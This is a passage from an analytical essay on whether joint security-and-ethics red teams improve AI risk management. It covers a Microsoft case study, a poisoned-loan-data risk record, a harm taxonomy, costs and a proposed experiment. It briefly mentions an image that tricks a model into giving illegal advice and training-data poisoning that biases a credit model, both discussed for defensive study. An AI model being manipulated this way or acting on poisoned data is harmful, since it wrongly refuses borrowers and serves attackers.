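Bullwinkel and colleagues show that one team can find both security flaws and ethical harms. They don't show that a joint team finds more than two separate teams would, because they don't compare the two arrangements. They are also Microsoft employees describing cases they chose. Of the five main cases, two involve ordinary users and one is a conventional software flaw. Only the other two, an image that tricks a model into giving illegal advice and an automated phone scam, combine an attack with harm to people.

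Microsoft asks its joint red team only to identify risks, and leaves the product teams to fix them. The paper doesn't report how many problems those teams fixed, how long they took or how many users suffered less harm as a result. The joint team was already at work when Shane Jones complained about Copilot Designer's sexualised images, but it isn't clear whether the team had tested that product.

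The team also depends on specialists elsewhere. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI helps define the harms, and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine are helping to write guidelines on distressed users. Because the team is a shared testing service that draws on several professions, its experience is little evidence of what would happen if a company dissolved its ethics team and gave the work to security.

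Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why even a joint team can't treat security flaws and harmful answers alike. Testers can usually reproduce an ordinary security flaw, explain it and judge how serious it is. When a model gives a harmful answer, they may not know how often it would recur, what caused it, or whether everyone would consider it harmful. The bank's joint team would therefore need repeated trials and a written policy on harm as well as a list of successful attacks.

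Feffer and Sinha (2024) gave an early warning about this work in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. After reviewing industry cases and the research literature, they concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". For example, a bank that sent its loan model to a red team for a week could truthfully announce that experts had tested it, even if they had never compared the model's training data with the original lenders' files.

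### One record for the poisoned loan model

A joint record could have made someone responsible for that check. The table shows how the bank might record the risk that a supplier's data contains false defaults for group B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Possible causes | Tampering at the supplier; honest clerical errors; a real change in defaults |
| People affected | Good borrowers in group B; in the earlier example, 40 wrongful refusals per 1,000 applications |
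| Control | Before training, compare a random sample of each group's records with the original lenders' files |
| Possible side effects | Discarding records that lenders can't confirm may leave too little data on group B; more staff see private files |
| Test | Run the old and new models on the same 1,000 applications; compare approval gaps and wrongful refusals |
| Owner | The lending department's data manager, with a budget for the checks |
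| Who can stop release | The head of security or the head of ethics; the chief risk officer decides within five working days whether to lift the stop |

The first row lists causes that look the same in the model's results. In the earlier example, the developers blamed the economy, and the ethics team trusted the supplier because security had approved it. Here, neither team has to guess the cause before acting. The test would show the approval gap rising from 6 to 26 percentage points, and either head could stop the release before the model refused any customers. The data manager would then look for the cause.

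A sample of fifty records would almost certainly expose the problem if one in ten were false. If only one in fifty were false, it would contain no false records more than a third of the time, and the bank would need about 150 records to have a 95% chance of finding one. The security team can calculate the sample size, but the ethics team should help decide how small a distortion is worth looking for, since that depends on how many wrongful refusals the bank will tolerate.

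The stopping rule prevents either team from outvoting the other, but it could also encourage overcautious stops. The five-day limit and the required written reason help reduce that risk. Another weakness of the record is that the control covers only the causes somebody thought of, whereas comparing the old and new models can reveal an unfair change that nobody predicted.

### Sixty-six harms and one score

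The bank would also need a way to describe and rank the harms in its record. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes a list of 66 harms in eleven categories, from damage to ecosystems to loss of financial privacy. Khan and Prithula argue that cybersecurity has traditionally focused on assets and so lacks words for much of the harm that attacks do to people and society. They also classify harms by who or what is affected, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible.

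The list helps people consider harms they might otherwise miss. A security analyst who would have written "integrity failure" beside the poisoned data could find "Algorithmic Discrimination & Bias against Individual" and perhaps "Loss of Individual Control, Agency, and Choice". An ethics reviewer might notice fraud or identity theft. Microsoft's record has a space for impact but no comparable list of victims, so the two could complement each other.

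Ranking harms is harder. Khan and Prithula put algorithmic discrimination under financial or occupational harm, the category they rate as easiest to reverse because compensation or a new job can often repair the damage, though they note that systematic exclusion can last longer. A bank that scored harms by category would probably rank an unfair refusal low, although the applicant may never learn that it was unfair and so never receive compensation.

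The researchers also rated how directly eleven ethical theories condemn each category, and reported strong or moderate agreement on all of them. The averages fit a scale from 0 for neutral to 3 for direct condemnation. The statistical tests seem to check only whether each average is above zero. No theory received a zero for any category, so the low p-values provide very little information. The ratings are the researchers' interpretations, and other philosophers might rate the theories differently.

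The theories differ more on how to weigh a harm. Suppose the bank compares 40 wrongful refusals (severity 2, lasting 6 months each) with a leak of 5 customers' debts (severity 3, lasting 60 months). If it multiplies people, severity and duration, the refusals score 480 and the leak 900. According to Khan and Prithula, utilitarians give duration great weight, while duty-based ethics gives it little. Without duration, the refusals score 80 and the leak 15, so the refusals would take priority instead.

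A company may avoid that argument by measuring everything in money or reputation, but then it counts mainly its own losses. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), the draft NIST guidance mentioned earlier, makes cybersecurity governance "central to all risk management activities", which is what critics of a security focus worry about. A single ranking can help executives divide a budget, but the bank should record how many people are harmed, and how badly, in a separate column.

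Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the total remaining risk acceptable. Excellent protection against theft therefore can't make up for an unacceptable rate of wrongful refusals, as it could if the risks were averaged into a single score.

### What joint work costs

Suppose the bank reviews 15 releases a year that affect both security and ethics, and each review takes six people two hours. That comes to 180 hours. Checking four supplier files at 40 hours each adds 160 hours. At £60 an hour, the 340 hours of joint work cost £20,400 a year.

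If the bank handles 200,000 applications a year, the poisoned model would wrongly refuse about 670 people in a month. At £600 profit per loan, the bank would lose about £400,000. The joint work would pay for itself if it prevented one such month every 20 years or so. A lender with 2,000 applications a year would lose only about £4,000 in a month, so joint work at the same cost would have to prevent about five such months a year. Nobody knows how often such attacks happen, and the earlier search for real incidents found none against a lender. For the small lender, the case for joint work depends on catching more common problems, such as accidental errors in the data, or on counting the applicants' losses as well as its own.

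Some drawbacks of working jointly are harder to measure in money. More people learn about weaknesses an attacker could use, and urgent repairs may have to wait for a meeting. Testers who move from software flaws to ethical harms may have to read abusive or disturbing material all day. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting them step away when they need to and supporting their mental health, which also takes money and time.

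### Testing whether joint review works

The AI Act could provide some easily collected evidence after December 2027, when deployers will have to send the results of their rights assessments to a regulator. Researchers could count how many assessments of credit models mention attacks as a possible cause of harm, and check whether companies with joint reviews mention attacks more often. These counts would show whether companies had considered the link between attacks and harm to people's rights, but they wouldn't measure whether anyone was better protected.

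A large developer could run a stronger test within its own company by planting faults, as in the comparison of companies proposed earlier. It could make two identical copies of each of 100 AI products and plant the same faults in both. Some faults would be purely technical, some would involve unfairness without an attacker, and some would involve an attack that causes unfair treatment. A joint team would test one copy, and separate security and ethics teams would test the other. The company would assign staff at random and give both arrangements the same total hours, including meetings.

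A joint team should do best on the third type. Suppose both arrangements find that fault in 50 products, only the joint team finds it in 25, only the separate teams find it in 10, and both miss it in 15. The joint team has found 75 faults and the separate teams 60. If the two arrangements were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The company should also check whether the joint team missed more of the purely technical or purely ethical faults because it spent hours in meetings.

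The company would then give the reports to its product teams and retest each copy after 90 days. If the product teams had fixed 40 faults under each arrangement, the joint team's 15 extra discoveries would have protected nobody, and the company would do better to spend its money on repairs.
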